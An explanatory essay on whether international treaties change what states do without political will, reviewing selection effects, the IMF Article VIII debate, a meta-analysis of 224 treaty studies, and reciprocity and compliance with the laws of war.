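# Whether international treaties change what states do when political will is absent

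## What the question means and what would count as an answer

A treaty is a written agreement that creates legal obligations between states. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010), a review of the research, counts some 3,000 treaties among many states and 27,000 between two. They govern trade, borders, alliances, pollution and the conduct of war, and no outside body has the power to enforce most of them. Political scientists and lawyers have long disagreed about whether a government will keep a treaty it would rather break. The answer matters for new treaties too, including proposed ones on AI in weapons and on the training of large AI models.

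Every state has ratified the Geneva Conventions of 1949, four treaties that protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war, yet breaches are common. The Global IHL Initiative's *Humanity in war*, the website of a campaign by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and six governments, cites about 130 armed conflicts and more than 1,600 attacks on health-care facilities in 2024. The ICRC's June 2026 statement, *The operational and humanitarian consequences of disregard for the rules of war*, cites a United Nations figure of 1,010 aid worker deaths in three years.

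These breach counts are grim, but they can't show whether the Conventions work, because they leave out the hospitals that nobody shelled and the prisoners whom nobody shot. The same count could occur under a treaty that did nothing or one that halved the harm.

### How a state joins a treaty, and how it leaves

Signing a treaty is usually only the first step toward joining it. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join, but it may decide not to. Russia signed the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), in 2000 and told the United Nations in 2016 that it did not intend to become a party, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Proposes ICC Protections at Summit With Vladimir Putin* recounts.

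Ratification is the formal act by which a signatory state agrees to be bound by a treaty. In most countries it requires a vote of the legislature. A state that never signed can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect. Either way, the state may attach a reservation, which excludes or changes the effect of part of the treaty for that state. Reservations are not allowed if the treaty forbids them or if they would defeat its purpose. Several terrorism conventions, for instance, let a state opt out of the clause that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice.

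Many treaties allow withdrawal after a notice period. Under the Geneva Conventions that period is a year, but a state that gives notice during a war stays bound until peace. The delay matters here because a government is most likely to want to leave when it is fighting.

Governments also adopt texts that create no legal duty. In November 2022, 83 states endorsed a declaration on bombing and shelling in towns. *Political Declaration on the Use of Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas* (2024), a guide by INEW, a network of campaign groups, describes it as a political commitment. Stern wording does not make such a text binding. When the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they declared that the ICC and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction", and Vladimir Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration. Within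 a treaty, however, wording matters a good deal. Simmons notes that lawyers treat "must" as the language of hard law and "should" as the language of soft law, and one treaty can contain both.

### Two bodies of law

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 deal mainly with weapons and tactics, while the Geneva Conventions protect people who are not fighting or have stopped. Two protocols of 1977 added rules on civil wars and on attacks that endanger civilians, and later treaties banned particular weapons such as landmines. Armies may not target civilians, homes, schools or hospitals. They must treat detainees humanely and care for the wounded of either side, and states must punish serious violations. Many of these rules are also customary law, which develops from practices that states accept as legally required. The United States,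 India and Israel never ratified the first of the 1977 protocols, but customary law still binds them to many of its rules. The Geneva Conventions have no court or permanent inspectors of their own. Complying with them can put a state at a disadvantage in the middle of a war, when a forbidden attack may look like the quickest way to win.

Counter-terrorism treaties mostly concern private persons. Between 1963 and 2014 governments agreed 19 universal instruments, meaning ones open to all states. Each deals with particular acts, such as hijacking, attacks on ships or diplomats, hostage-taking, bombing, the theft of nuclear material or the financing of terrorism. Governments took this approach because they could not agree on a general definition of terrorism, and they still have not. A party undertakes to make the act a crime in its own law and, under most of the conventions, to prosecute a suspect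 found on its territory or extradite the suspect to a state that will. This is politically easy when the government has no ties to the suspect or sympathy for them, but harder when the suspect is an ally, an agent of the state or a member of a movement that the government supports.

### Measuring political will before the treaty

People who deplore breaches of these treaties often blame a lack of political will. *Understanding ‘Political Will’*, an appendix on the British government's publications site, describes the phrase as a catch-all, too vague to explain much. This vagueness makes the question about treaties impossible to test if an observer infers a government's will from what it does after it joins. Every state that keeps the treaty would then count as having had the will, and every state that breaks it as having lacked it. No state could ever keep a treaty without will, so the answer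 to the question would be "no" whatever happened.

To avoid circularity, we must define political will without reference to later compliance. Here it means a government's readiness, apart from any treaty, to accept the burdens of doing what the treaty requires. This is close to the definition in *Defining Political Will* by Post, Raile and Raile (2010). They require that a sufficient set of decision makers intends to support a particular initiative and that the support is committed. They acknowledge that commitment is hard to ascertain, but point out that outsiders can observe signals of it, as well as the influences and constraints on action.

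In this definition of political will, "a sufficient set" means the people who can make the state do what the treaty requires, so a foreign minister's enthusiasm counts for little if the general staff is opposed. "A particular initiative" means that will must be judged separately for each initiative, since a government can be willing to spare hospitals but unwilling to give up landmines.

Four kinds of evidence are available before a state joins:

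- what its forces or courts did in earlier cases;
- what it paid for, such as weapons stocks, legal advisers or training;
- what orders and manuals it issued;
- what policy its leaders stated.

Stated policy is the weakest of these kinds of evidence because a government can easily say things it doesn't mean, though an open refusal is informative. Budgets and orders are harder to fake. An open letter in The Wire's *Over 100 International Law Experts Detail Profound Concerns About Israel US War* used evidence of this sort in 2026. The signatories objected to the strikes on Iran, to threats by senior US officials, and to what they called the "decimation" of the US government's structures for limiting civilian harm. They are critics of the war, and their account of the motive is their own interpretation. But anyone can check whether an office still has staff without first deciding whether a particular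 strike was lawful.

A government that expects to join a treaty may change its conduct during the negotiations, so the best evidence of its political will comes from before they began. Will can also change for reasons unrelated to the treaty, most obviously when a new government takes office.

*Understanding change as politics not political will*, a guide from the British foreign ministry, raises a more serious objection to the whole notion of political will. It argues that failures to act usually reflect problems of collective action, where each party would gain from joint effort but none wants to act alone. This objection matters for treaties, because a government may be willing to give up a weapon if its rivals do, but not by itself. On the definition above, such a government lacks the will, because it would not give up the weapon without the treaty. But it is much easier for a treaty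 to influence than a government that wants the weapon whatever its rivals do, so evidence about one kind of government should not be treated as evidence about the other.

### Compliance and treaty effect

Compliance is conduct that matches the rule, whatever the reason for it. Treaty effect is the difference between what a state does under the treaty and what it would have done without it. Either can occur without the other. A landlocked state with no navy that joins a ban on sea mines complies, but the treaty has no effect on what it does. A coastal state that laid 10,000 mines a year before joining and still lays 1,000 is in breach, but if it would otherwise have kept laying 10,000, the treaty has prevented 9,000 a year.

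Simmons makes the same point about trade: governments could comply fully with agreements that require very little, and trade would hardly change. The gap between compliance and effect can be worse in war. Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, argues in a passage quoted by Just Security that belligerents now cite the absence of clear violations to justify death and destruction on the scale that humanitarian law was meant to prevent. If she is right, even an accurate count of violations would miss part of the law's failure.

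Nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty, so many researchers instead compare states that ratified with states that did not. This comparison can overstate a treaty's effect because states already inclined to comply are the ones that join, a problem known as a selection effect. It can also understate the effect since, as Simmons points out, a state that never ratified may adopt the norm too.

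Answering "yes" therefore requires a government that had shown it was unwilling before it joined a treaty, a change in its conduct afterward, and some reason to think the change would not have happened anyway. The evidence is much more convincing if it also shows how the treaty caused the change, for example through fear of retaliation or a ruling by the country's own courts. Well-documented cases of unwilling governments that show no such change are evidence for "no".

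### Three rival claims

The most sceptical claim is that treaties only record what governments already intend to do, so good compliance is no surprise. Simmons associates this position with George Downs and his colleagues (1996) and with Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner (2005). In their work, international law is largely a by-product of the interests that drive states' conduct. Downs and his colleagues thought that deep cooperation was possible but needed correspondingly strong enforcement, and that many treaties with good compliance records had demanded little.

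Against this, many scholars hold that treaties can replace missing will with pressure from outside the government. The core idea is the self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps as long as it gains more from keeping it than from breaking it. Robert Keohane argued in 1984 that governments comply because they care about their reputation, fear retaliation and worry about the precedent a breach would set. Part of this is reciprocity, in which a state keeps a rule because the other side keeps it and would answer a breach in kind. Andrew Guzman emphasizes reputation and regards a treaty as the fullest pledge of its reputation that a state can make. Xinyuan Dai looks at pressure within the country, where voters can learn from treaty bodies' reports what their government has done and punish it.

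The two camps disagree about whether the burdens attached to a treaty filter states or constrain them. Some burdens come before joining, such as a hard fight in the legislature. They show other states which governments are sincere, but as Simmons observes, such signals predict compliance without explaining it, because a sincere government would have behaved well regardless. Other burdens come after a breach, and if they are heavy enough they can change what an unwilling government finds worthwhile. Only these later burdens help the case for pressure, and they have limits. Reputation carries over poorly between unrelated issues and has little effect where conduct is hard to observe. Punishing a violator also burdens the punishers, so each may leave it to the others.

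The most hopeful claim is that treaties can create political will over time. Thomas Risse and Kathryn Sikkink describe socialisation, in which a principle becomes a widely accepted norm and officials eventually adopt it as their own. Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks describe a shallower process, acculturation, in which officials copy their peers' practice to gain standing among them. This may produce a new law but little change in how soldiers behave. Persuasion goes deeper, but Jeffrey Checkel expects it to work best on elites without firm prior views, and the governments in question often have very firm ones.

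The claims lead to different expectations. If treaties only record existing will, states' conduct should follow their interests and changes of government, whether or not they ratify. If treaties work through pressure, conduct should improve where somebody can penalize violations and worsen again when that threat disappears. If treaties create will, budgets, manuals and stated policy should shift some years after a state joins, and the new conduct should continue after the pressure ends. No single claim has to hold for every treaty, and most researchers now draw on more than one.

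### The campaign to renew political will

The ICRC, which has a mandate to work for the faithful application of humanitarian law, launched the Global IHL Initiative in September 2024 with Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa. The initiative aims to make that law a political priority again and does not propose new law. Arab News' *Red Cross chief urges international law respect amid rampant abuses* reports that the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told delegates in Geneva in November 2026, "We don't need stricter rules," and said that political commitment to the existing ones was missing.

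Membership grew from 89 states in September 2025 to 127 by early November 2026, and more than 160 states took part in the discussions. Their main product is a set of guidelines, published by the ICRC on 3 November, on how armed forces should speak of enemies and civilians and how authorities should monitor their own side's use of social media. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *160 Staaten wollen Einhaltung des Kriegsrechts verbessern* lists further proposals, including protective zones around essential facilities, safe sea corridors for relief supplies and better checks on information about possible targets. A conference of leaders in Jordan, planned for 7 December 2026, is due to end with a political declaration, according to Blick's *La Suisse réclame des actes concrets pour préserver les civils en guerre*.

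All of this is advice or political commitment, and membership is poor evidence of will. The ICRC's *Global Initiative to galvanise political commitment to international humanitarian law* asks for no financial contribution, and when 66 states had joined, an ICRC speaker said they had never been invited to confirm their adherence formally. Joining requires so little that it cannot separate committed governments from the rest. The founders' statement of September 2025, the Global IHL Initiative's *World leaders united in defence of international humanitarian law*, does call for money for compliance, "including in ongoing conflicts", as well as proper training of armed forces and national legislation. If a government at war put new money into those things, that would be much better evidence of its will than its membership.

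## How willing states select themselves into treaties

A selection effect can make a treaty look effective when it has changed nothing. Suppose the world has 100 states, and 60 of them would obey a certain rule with or without a treaty. When a treaty containing the rule opens for ratification, 50 of the willing states join, along with 10 unwilling ones that want the good publicity. If the treaty changes no state's conduct, 50 of its 60 members still obey the rule, compared with 10 of the 40 states outside it.

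| | Would comply anyway | Would not comply | Total | Share complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratify | 50 | 10 | 60 | 83% |
| Stay out | 10 | 30 | 40 | 25% |

An observer who treated the difference between members and non-members as the treaty's effect would report an effect of 58 percentage points, when the true effect is zero.

Now suppose the treaty has some effect, and 3 of the 10 unwilling ratifiers start to comply. Compliance among ratifiers rises to 53 out of 60, or 88%, and the gap grows to 63 points, of which the treaty caused only 5. Those 5 points are an average over all 60 ratifiers, but 50 of them had nothing to change. The treaty changed the behavior of 30% of the other 10. A small average effect can therefore hide a large effect on unwilling governments.

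The gap in compliance between members and outsiders can shrink as a treaty changes more states' conduct. If 3 of the 30 unwilling outsiders also adopt the rule because the treaty made it respectable, compliance outside rises to 13 out of 40, about 33%, and the gap falls to 56 points. The gap is now smaller than when the treaty had no effect, although six states have changed their conduct.

### Treaties that are easy to keep

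Governments also write the treaties they join. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made the sceptics' case about undemanding treaties. They were replying to what they called the managerial school, whose members included the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. The managerial school had observed that states mostly keep their treaties even though nobody punishes breaches, and inferred that punishment matters little.

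Downs and his colleagues compare this inference to the reasoning of a school board member who wants to cut spending on music. She counts wrong notes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and in a district that made no cuts. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, but her own orchestra may have switched to easier pieces.

A treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth is therefore the effect the treaty would have if states complied fully.

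A model of two countries that tax each other's imports shows why treaties that require large policy changes need enforcement. Each government gains from protecting its own industries whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cut tariffs. Without an agreement, each charges a 100% tariff. If one side breaks an agreed cut, the other raises its own tariffs for a fixed number of periods. A 5% cut will hold if this punishment lasts two periods. With larger cuts, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the punishment must last longer. Even a permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on assumed payoffs and a 5% interest rate, but the logic applies more generally. A penalty works only if it takes away at least as much as the violator gains, and the violator gains more when the treaty requires larger changes.

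If this is right, treaties without much enforcement should mostly be shallow, and Downs and colleagues found that Cold War arms control largely fitted that prediction. The first US-Soviet strategic arms agreement, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building. The second, signed in 1979, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. The 1991 START treaty was much deeper, cutting warheads by 40%. But the Soviet political system was collapsing, so its earlier arms production is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaty. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer looks shallower than its reputation, because most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification.

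Chayes and Chayes argued instead that few governments set out to cheat. Treaty language is often vague, some states lack the money or staff to comply, and economic or social changes can make a promise given in good faith hard to keep. They therefore recommended better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. They also objected to punishment on practical grounds, because only major powers can impose sanctions alone, sanctions work mainly against weak states, and retaliation can set off a long series of reprisals. Openness might deter cheating even without sanctions, because a government that expects to be discovered has less to gain.

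A government that wants to comply with a treaty but can't afford the required inspectors violates the treaty despite having the political will to keep it. Its violation is therefore not evidence of whether treaties can change what unwilling governments do.

Lack of capacity, however, doesn't explain some prominent treaty breaches. Under the naval treaty that the major powers signed in Washington in 1922, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, and two American aircraft carriers were nearly 3,000 tons over the 33,000-ton limit. Both navies were able to weigh their ships. Violations of the postwar trade agreement known as GATT came mostly from governments that gave in to domestic industries seeking protection. Downs and colleagues suspect that leaders deliberately keep penalties in trade agreements low enough to allow an occasional breach when the domestic reward is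 large.

They also use a case from the managerial school's own literature, Ronald Mitchell's study of oil tankers. For more than two decades, an international limit on dumping oil at sea had little success. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, which reduced a tanker's cargo space and cost its owner money. Compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could now see a breach, which supports the case for openness, but ports could also turn a tanker away or detain it, at a cost of about $20,000 a day. The treaty clearly changed shipowners' conduct against their wishes, but the governments enforcing it were punishing shipowners rather than themselves.

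Downs and colleagues acknowledge that new technology, changing prices, domestic political change and new ideas have together done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement. They also admit that their measure of depth is crude.

Their evidence concerns arms, trade and pollution, but humanitarian law doesn't fit the picture of shallow treaties with few breaches. The Geneva Conventions demand a great deal of an army at war, although a government at peace gives up little by ratifying them. By the logic of the tariff model, a deep treaty with little enforcement should be violated often, as the Geneva Conventions are.

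### Simmons, von Stein and the IMF

Political scientists debated the selection problem in unusual detail in a dispute over a currency rule. Article VIII of the treaty that founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF) obliges states that accept it not to restrict ordinary international payments, so that an importer, for example, can obtain foreign currency to pay a supplier. A government running short of reserves may badly want to impose restrictions. Members choose when to accept the obligation and cannot formally withdraw later. The IMF does not directly reward them for accepting.

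In 2000 Beth Simmons reported that states that had accepted Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than otherwise similar states that had not. She argued that acceptance discouraged restrictions because a government that broke its promise would damage its reputation with markets.

Five years later, von Stein (2005) reanalysed the data in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, covering up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997. In the raw figures, signatories restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. But among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already dropped from 70% to 31% about four years before signing. States that would sign within four years did not differ statistically in their behaviour from those that had already signed. The IMF's procedure helps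 explain this, since its staff first urged members to lift restrictions and usually recommended signing only afterwards.

Simmons had controlled for economic conditions, but nobody can directly measure a government's commitment to open markets. A selection model tries to correct for such hidden causes by estimating two relationships together:

- inclination to sign = measured conditions + μ
- inclination to restrict payments = baseline + measured conditions + ε

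Here μ and ε stand for everything the researcher cannot measure. If the two are unrelated, an ordinary regression gives an unbiased estimate of the treaty's effect. If the hidden causes that make a state sign also make it less likely to restrict payments, the correlation between μ and ε is negative, and the regression overstates the treaty's effect by including theirs. If the correlation is positive, the regression understates the treaty's effect.

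Von Stein estimated the second relationship separately for signatories and non-signatories. The correlation was −0.53 for signatories, which is strong evidence of selection. For non-signatories it was −0.34, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. She then predicted how an average non-signatory would have behaved had it signed. In the first year after it lifted its restrictions, signing would have made it 13 percentage points less likely to reimpose them. From the second year on, the effect almost vanished. She concluded that Article VIII worked mainly as a screen, because signing was demanding enough to keep out most governments that would not have complied.

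Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that selection was a real problem, but that treaties could both screen states and constrain them. A government can sign sincerely and later be tempted to break its promise, and having signed may then hold it back. They also argued that a state may change its conduct before signing because of the treaty, to make sure it can keep its word. Von Stein had anticipated this argument and pointed out that conduct got somewhat worse after the year of signature, which is hard to reconcile with a government carefully building a reputation. States that eventually signed had also behaved better than the others long before signing.

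Simmons and Hopkins's statistical objections were harder to answer. Von Stein's model included a variable that equals one only in the years after a state has signed. Because this variable predicts signature perfectly, the standard estimation method has no valid solution when the model includes it. They also reran the model without the correction for selection. The estimated effects rose only from 10 to 14 points for states that had restricted payments in the previous year, and from 13 to 16 for those one year further from their last restriction. Most of the drop from 27 points came from other choices, above all how the model handled the time since a state's last restriction. This weakens von Stein's case, but it also means that Simmons's original estimate depended heavily on a technical choice that could reasonably have been made differently.

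Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which pairs each state that joined with a similar one that did not. They followed 66 signatories from four years before signing to one year after, and searched for matches among 1,634 comparable periods without a signing. They used a country's openness to foreign capital, GATT membership and level of democracy as stand-ins for political will. Most possible comparisons were useless because a typical non-signatory had an estimated 2% chance of signing, compared with 43% for a typical signatory. They found close matches for 42 to 47 signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data.

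| Estimate | Reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Raw difference between signatories and others | 50 points |
| Simmons's original model | up to 27 points |
| Von Stein, first year without restrictions | 13 points |
| Von Stein, later years | close to zero |
| Simmons and Hopkins, year of signing | 18 points |
| Simmons and Hopkins, year after signing | 24 points |

The matched estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the year after signing runs from 4 to 43 points, and the one for the year of signing just includes zero. The IMF generally did not let states sign while they still had restrictions, so part of any early drop may come from states meeting that condition rather than from the legal duty. Matching also fails if the paired governments differ in some unmeasured way.

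The matched signatories are more relevant to unwilling governments than the average signatory is. In one matched sample, 66% still restricted payments the year before they signed, so they had not already changed their policy. But the comparison ends a year after signature, too early to test von Stein's claim that the effect fades. I would not use this exchange to put a single number on the effect. Signing probably held some governments to their new policy for a year or so, but there is no good evidence that it held them for longer.

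### Other ways to remove the bias

Both corrections are harder to apply to humanitarian law. Matching needs similar states outside the treaty, and there are none for the Geneva Conventions. A selection model needs a variable that affects whether a state joins but has no other connection to its conduct. Simmons and Hopkins objected that von Stein had given no reason to think her variables met that condition, and it is hard to think of a variable that would meet it for a treaty on war. Without one, the result depends on an untestable assumption about the statistical distribution of the hidden causes.

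A simpler approach is to compare the same state before and after it joins. This controls for whatever is constant about the state, such as its location or legal tradition, but not for a change of government that leads to both ratification and better conduct. The result also depends on the baseline year. Much of the improvement under Article VIII had already happened by the year before signature, so a comparison starting then leaves it out, while one starting six years before signature makes all of the improvement look like an effect of the treaty.

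Researchers can improve on this by tracking a comparison group over the same years. In a synthetic control analysis, they combine several other countries, weighted so that the mixture follows the state's record before it joined, and then check whether the two diverge afterward. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* applies this method to child deaths and vaccination. The method still goes wrong if something besides the treaty happened to the joining state at about the same time. For landmines, researchers have compared governments with rebel groups, which cannot ratify the ban, but rebels also differ from governments in many other ways.

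The remaining approach uses other states' decisions. If a government is more likely to ratify when its neighbours do, researchers can isolate the part of its ratification that follows from theirs and test whether its conduct changes with it. They can also study a state whose own membership stays the same while a third state ratifies. In both cases the change comes from outside the government being studied, so its own political will is less likely to bias the result. But the approach works only if neighbours' ratification is not connected to the state's conduct in some other way, and it easily could be. A wave of democratic revolutions, for instance, may bring both ratification and restraint to a whole region. The results also apply only to states that respond to their neighbours, which may exclude the treaty's most determined opponents.

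Selection sometimes biases the comparison against treaties. According to the same work on the children's convention, some governments ratify human rights treaties with no intention of keeping them, to gain admission to an international organisation or avoid criticism. If the worst offenders have the most to gain from looking respectable, members will behave worse than non-members, and a harmless or even useful treaty will appear to do damage.

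### What 224 studies found

The broadest attempt to add up the evidence is by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Their search, which the study's leader described for Democracy Without Borders, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. Only 82 reported their results in enough detail for the team to pool them, and these covered 53 treaties, according to an interview with one of the researchers in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

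| Field | Pooled result |
|---|---|
| Trade and finance | Consistent effects in the intended direction |
| Environment | No significant effect |
| Human rights | No significant effect |
| Humanitarian | No significant effect |
| Maritime | No significant effect |
| Security | No significant effect |

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, that the children's convention was associated with poorer human rights practices and more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may have signed for the diplomatic rewards. Such selection is a more plausible explanation than the treaty causing child labour.

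Outside trade and finance, the only feature of treaty design associated with better results was an enforcement mechanism, meaning that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific consequence such as a financial penalty or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This favours Downs and his colleagues over the managerial school. But trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement, which fits poorly with the argument that deeper trade agreements needed stronger penalties. Enforcement was also not assigned to treaties at random. Governments that accept a court with real powers may be the ones that expect to obey it, so the finding could mean that penalties change conduct or only that they discourage unwilling states from joining.

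The team found larger effects when researchers measured them at signature than at ratification or when the treaty took legal force. Poirier and Hoffman think this could be because negotiation itself changes what governments see as normal, but the same pattern would appear if governments signed after they had already decided to change, as many did with Article VIII. Treaties negotiated among fewer states were also more effective, and Poirier acknowledged in the interview that their members might have been like-minded to begin with.

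Pooling studies can also make it harder to compare fields. In their plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) said they would be "liberal" in combining different laws, populations and outcomes, and expected the results to vary a great deal. They planned to divide each difference in outcomes by its standard deviation, which puts measures as different as vaccination and carbon emissions on one scale. The policymakers' summary instead describes a conversion to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its margin of uncertainty, so it reflects how clearly an effect differs from zero, and a tiny effect in a very large dataset can score higher than a big one in a small dataset. Some of the contrast between fields may arise because trade economists often have records for thousands of pairs of countries,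 while students of war have far fewer cases.

The positive finding for trade probably doesn't depend entirely on this one review. Later estimates of the World Trade Organization's effect on trade are also positive on average, although they depend heavily on how each study was done and differ between sectors and between richer and poorer countries.

There is much less evidence for the negative finding on war and security. The 53 pooled treaties average fewer than nine per field, and Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties outside trade and finance either have not worked or have not been rigorously studied, which are very different situations. Pooling also averages willing and unwilling members together, so such a review could easily find no significant effect for a treaty that changed the behavior of 3 of its 10 reluctant parties, like the one in the invented example.

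## Reciprocity between enemies in war

An army that breaks the laws of war rarely faces a court while the fighting lasts, but its enemy may retaliate in kind. Reciprocity is therefore the most obvious way for a treaty to restrain a government that would gain from a breach. For this to work, the treaty must define a breach clearly enough that both sides recognize one. Each side must also expect the other to show restraint, because an army that expects a gas attack has little reason not to use gas itself. Finally, each side must be able and willing to retaliate with a breach of its own.

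Reciprocity between enemies can fail from the start if a treaty defines the banned act loosely. A declaration signed at The Hague in 1899 banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. When German troops released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, Germany claimed that the ban did not apply because the gas came from cylinders rather than projectiles. The political scientist James Morrow recounts the episode in a draft of his book on the laws of war, presented at IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a seminar series at New York University. In *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century*, a chapter of the finished book, Morrow (2014) argues that ratification creates a shared expectation of restraint, which the threat of retaliation enforces when self-control fails.

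### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists represent this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two armies choose at the same time whether to respect a rule or break it. Each number measures how good an outcome is for the army that is choosing.

| | Enemy respects the rule | Enemy breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Respect the rule | 3 (R) | 0 |
| Break the rule | 5 (T) | 1 (P) |

In a single round, an army does better by breaking the rule whatever the enemy does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the enemy keeps the rule, and 1 instead of 0 if the enemy breaks it. Both armies therefore break the rule and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by keeping it.

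If the war goes on for many rounds, an army must also consider what its breach will cost it later. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government gives to the next round compared with this one. It is lower for an impatient government and for one that expects the war to end soon. Suppose that each army respects the rule until the other breaks it, and then breaks it in every later round. The value of each course is:

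- lasting restraint: R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)
- a breach now: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good as a breach when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. A government with a δ of 0.6 gets 7.5 from restraint and 6.5 from a breach, so it holds back. At a δ of 0.4 it gets 5 from restraint and about 5.7 from a breach, so it commits the breach.

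The threshold rises when a breach is more tempting. If breaking the rule alone is worth 9 instead of 5, δ must be at least 0.75. The threshold also rises when retaliation hurts less. If mutual violation is worth 2.5 instead of 1, δ must be at least 0.8. If it is worth 3, the threshold is 1 and retaliation deters nobody. Permanent retaliation is the harshest case, so the threshold is higher when retaliation is temporary. In the original example, it is about 0.62 if the armies return to restraint after two rounds of retaliation. Slow detection also raises the threshold, because the violator keeps its advantage for longer.

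A high enough δ makes lasting restraint possible but doesn't ensure it. If each army expects the other to break the rule in every round, breaking it is the best reply for both, however much they value the future. The treaty can matter here, even though it adds no punishment, because two governments that ratify it tell each other publicly which rule they mean to follow and what they will treat as a breach. This can sway a government that would give up a weapon only if its enemy did, but not one that likes mutual violation as much as mutual restraint.

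### Two studies of treaty members at war

Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, studied all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that members of the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than non-members. The same was true of democratic members, and of wars in which both sides had joined. The results were consistent when they excluded the world wars or military occupations, or counted only a state's own ratification. States killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas, long wars and wars with expansive aims. Valentino and colleagues infer that governments target civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or to damage the enemy's war production.

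Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, attributed more influence to the treaties. He found that reciprocity was stronger when both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty (joint ratification). A state's own ratification was associated with better conduct only for democracies. His book *Order within anarchy* (Morrow 2014) reports that joint ratification strengthens compliance as well as reciprocity.

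The IILJ draft describes the method in detail, though some figures may have changed before the book appeared. Morrow and his assistants divided the wars between states, from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991, into pairs of enemies. They judged how each side treated the other on nine issues, including prisoners, the wounded, civilians, gas and conduct at sea. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case. They scored how bad and how frequent the violations were and combined the scores into four levels. Of 947 cases with usable evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% noncompliance.

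Enemies tended to behave alike, and in more than 90% of cases their conduct differed by no more than one level. Retaliation would produce this pattern, but so would a long and bitter war that made both armies behave worse. Morrow therefore used a statistical technique that replaces the enemy's actual conduct with a prediction from other variables, to separate the enemy's influence on a side from that side's influence on the enemy.

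The raw figures show little sign that ratification affects compliance. States reached full or high compliance in 77% of the cases where both sides had ratified and 70% of the rest. The rate was 73% whether or not the state itself had ratified. Morrow finds stronger results after controlling for the issue, the type of government, the balance of power and the intensity of the war. When both sides had ratified, a democracy's response to serious violations was 26% stronger than when neither had, and 162% stronger than when it alone had. For other governments, the figures were 43% and 117%. Joint ratification also made full compliance modestly more likely.

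These results depend a good deal on the controls. In Morrow's data, the raw gap between two enemies' conduct averaged 0.50 where both had ratified, 0.50 where neither had, and 0.66 where only one had. Morrow also added up the two sides' scores, which gives 2 when both complied fully and 8 at worst. Joint ratification was associated with the largest improvement on issues where any soldier can commit a violation, such as the treatment of prisoners, the wounded and civilians. The average total on those issues was 5.09 where neither side had ratified and 4.40 where both had. On issues that give individual soldiers few opportunities to commit violations, such as gas and ceasefires, the averages were 3.21 and 2.84. The difference on these issues was mostly in whether violations began at all. Both sides complied fully in 57% of pairs when both had ratified and in 37% when neither had.

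| | Valentino and colleagues | Morrow |
|---|---|---|
| Wars | Between states, 1900–2003 | Between states, 1900–1991 |
| Unit | A state or coalition in a war, with the world wars split into fronts | One state's conduct toward one enemy on one issue |
| Outcome | Civilians killed intentionally | Four levels of compliance |
| Issues | Civilians | Nine, including civilians |
| Joint ratification | No detectable effect | Stronger retaliation, somewhat more restraint |

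The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. In Morrow's data, civilians fared worst of all the groups and objects the laws protect. They usually can't hit back, and any armed soldier can harm them. The improvement he found on such issues averages civilians together with prisoners, the wounded and cultural property, so civilians may not have benefited at all. A count of deliberate killings also includes people killed in the bombing of cities, whereas Morrow treats bombing as a separate issue on which no treaty had ever come into force.

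The scales also differ. A massacre of thousands and one of millions can both fall into Morrow's lowest level, but they differ greatly in a count of the dead. A treaty that improved the treatment of the wounded would raise his scores without changing the civilian death toll. His unit of analysis also gives more weight to the world wars. The First World War alone yields 44 possible pairings before he removes those that never fought or that shared a command, and he counts each remaining pairing once for every issue.

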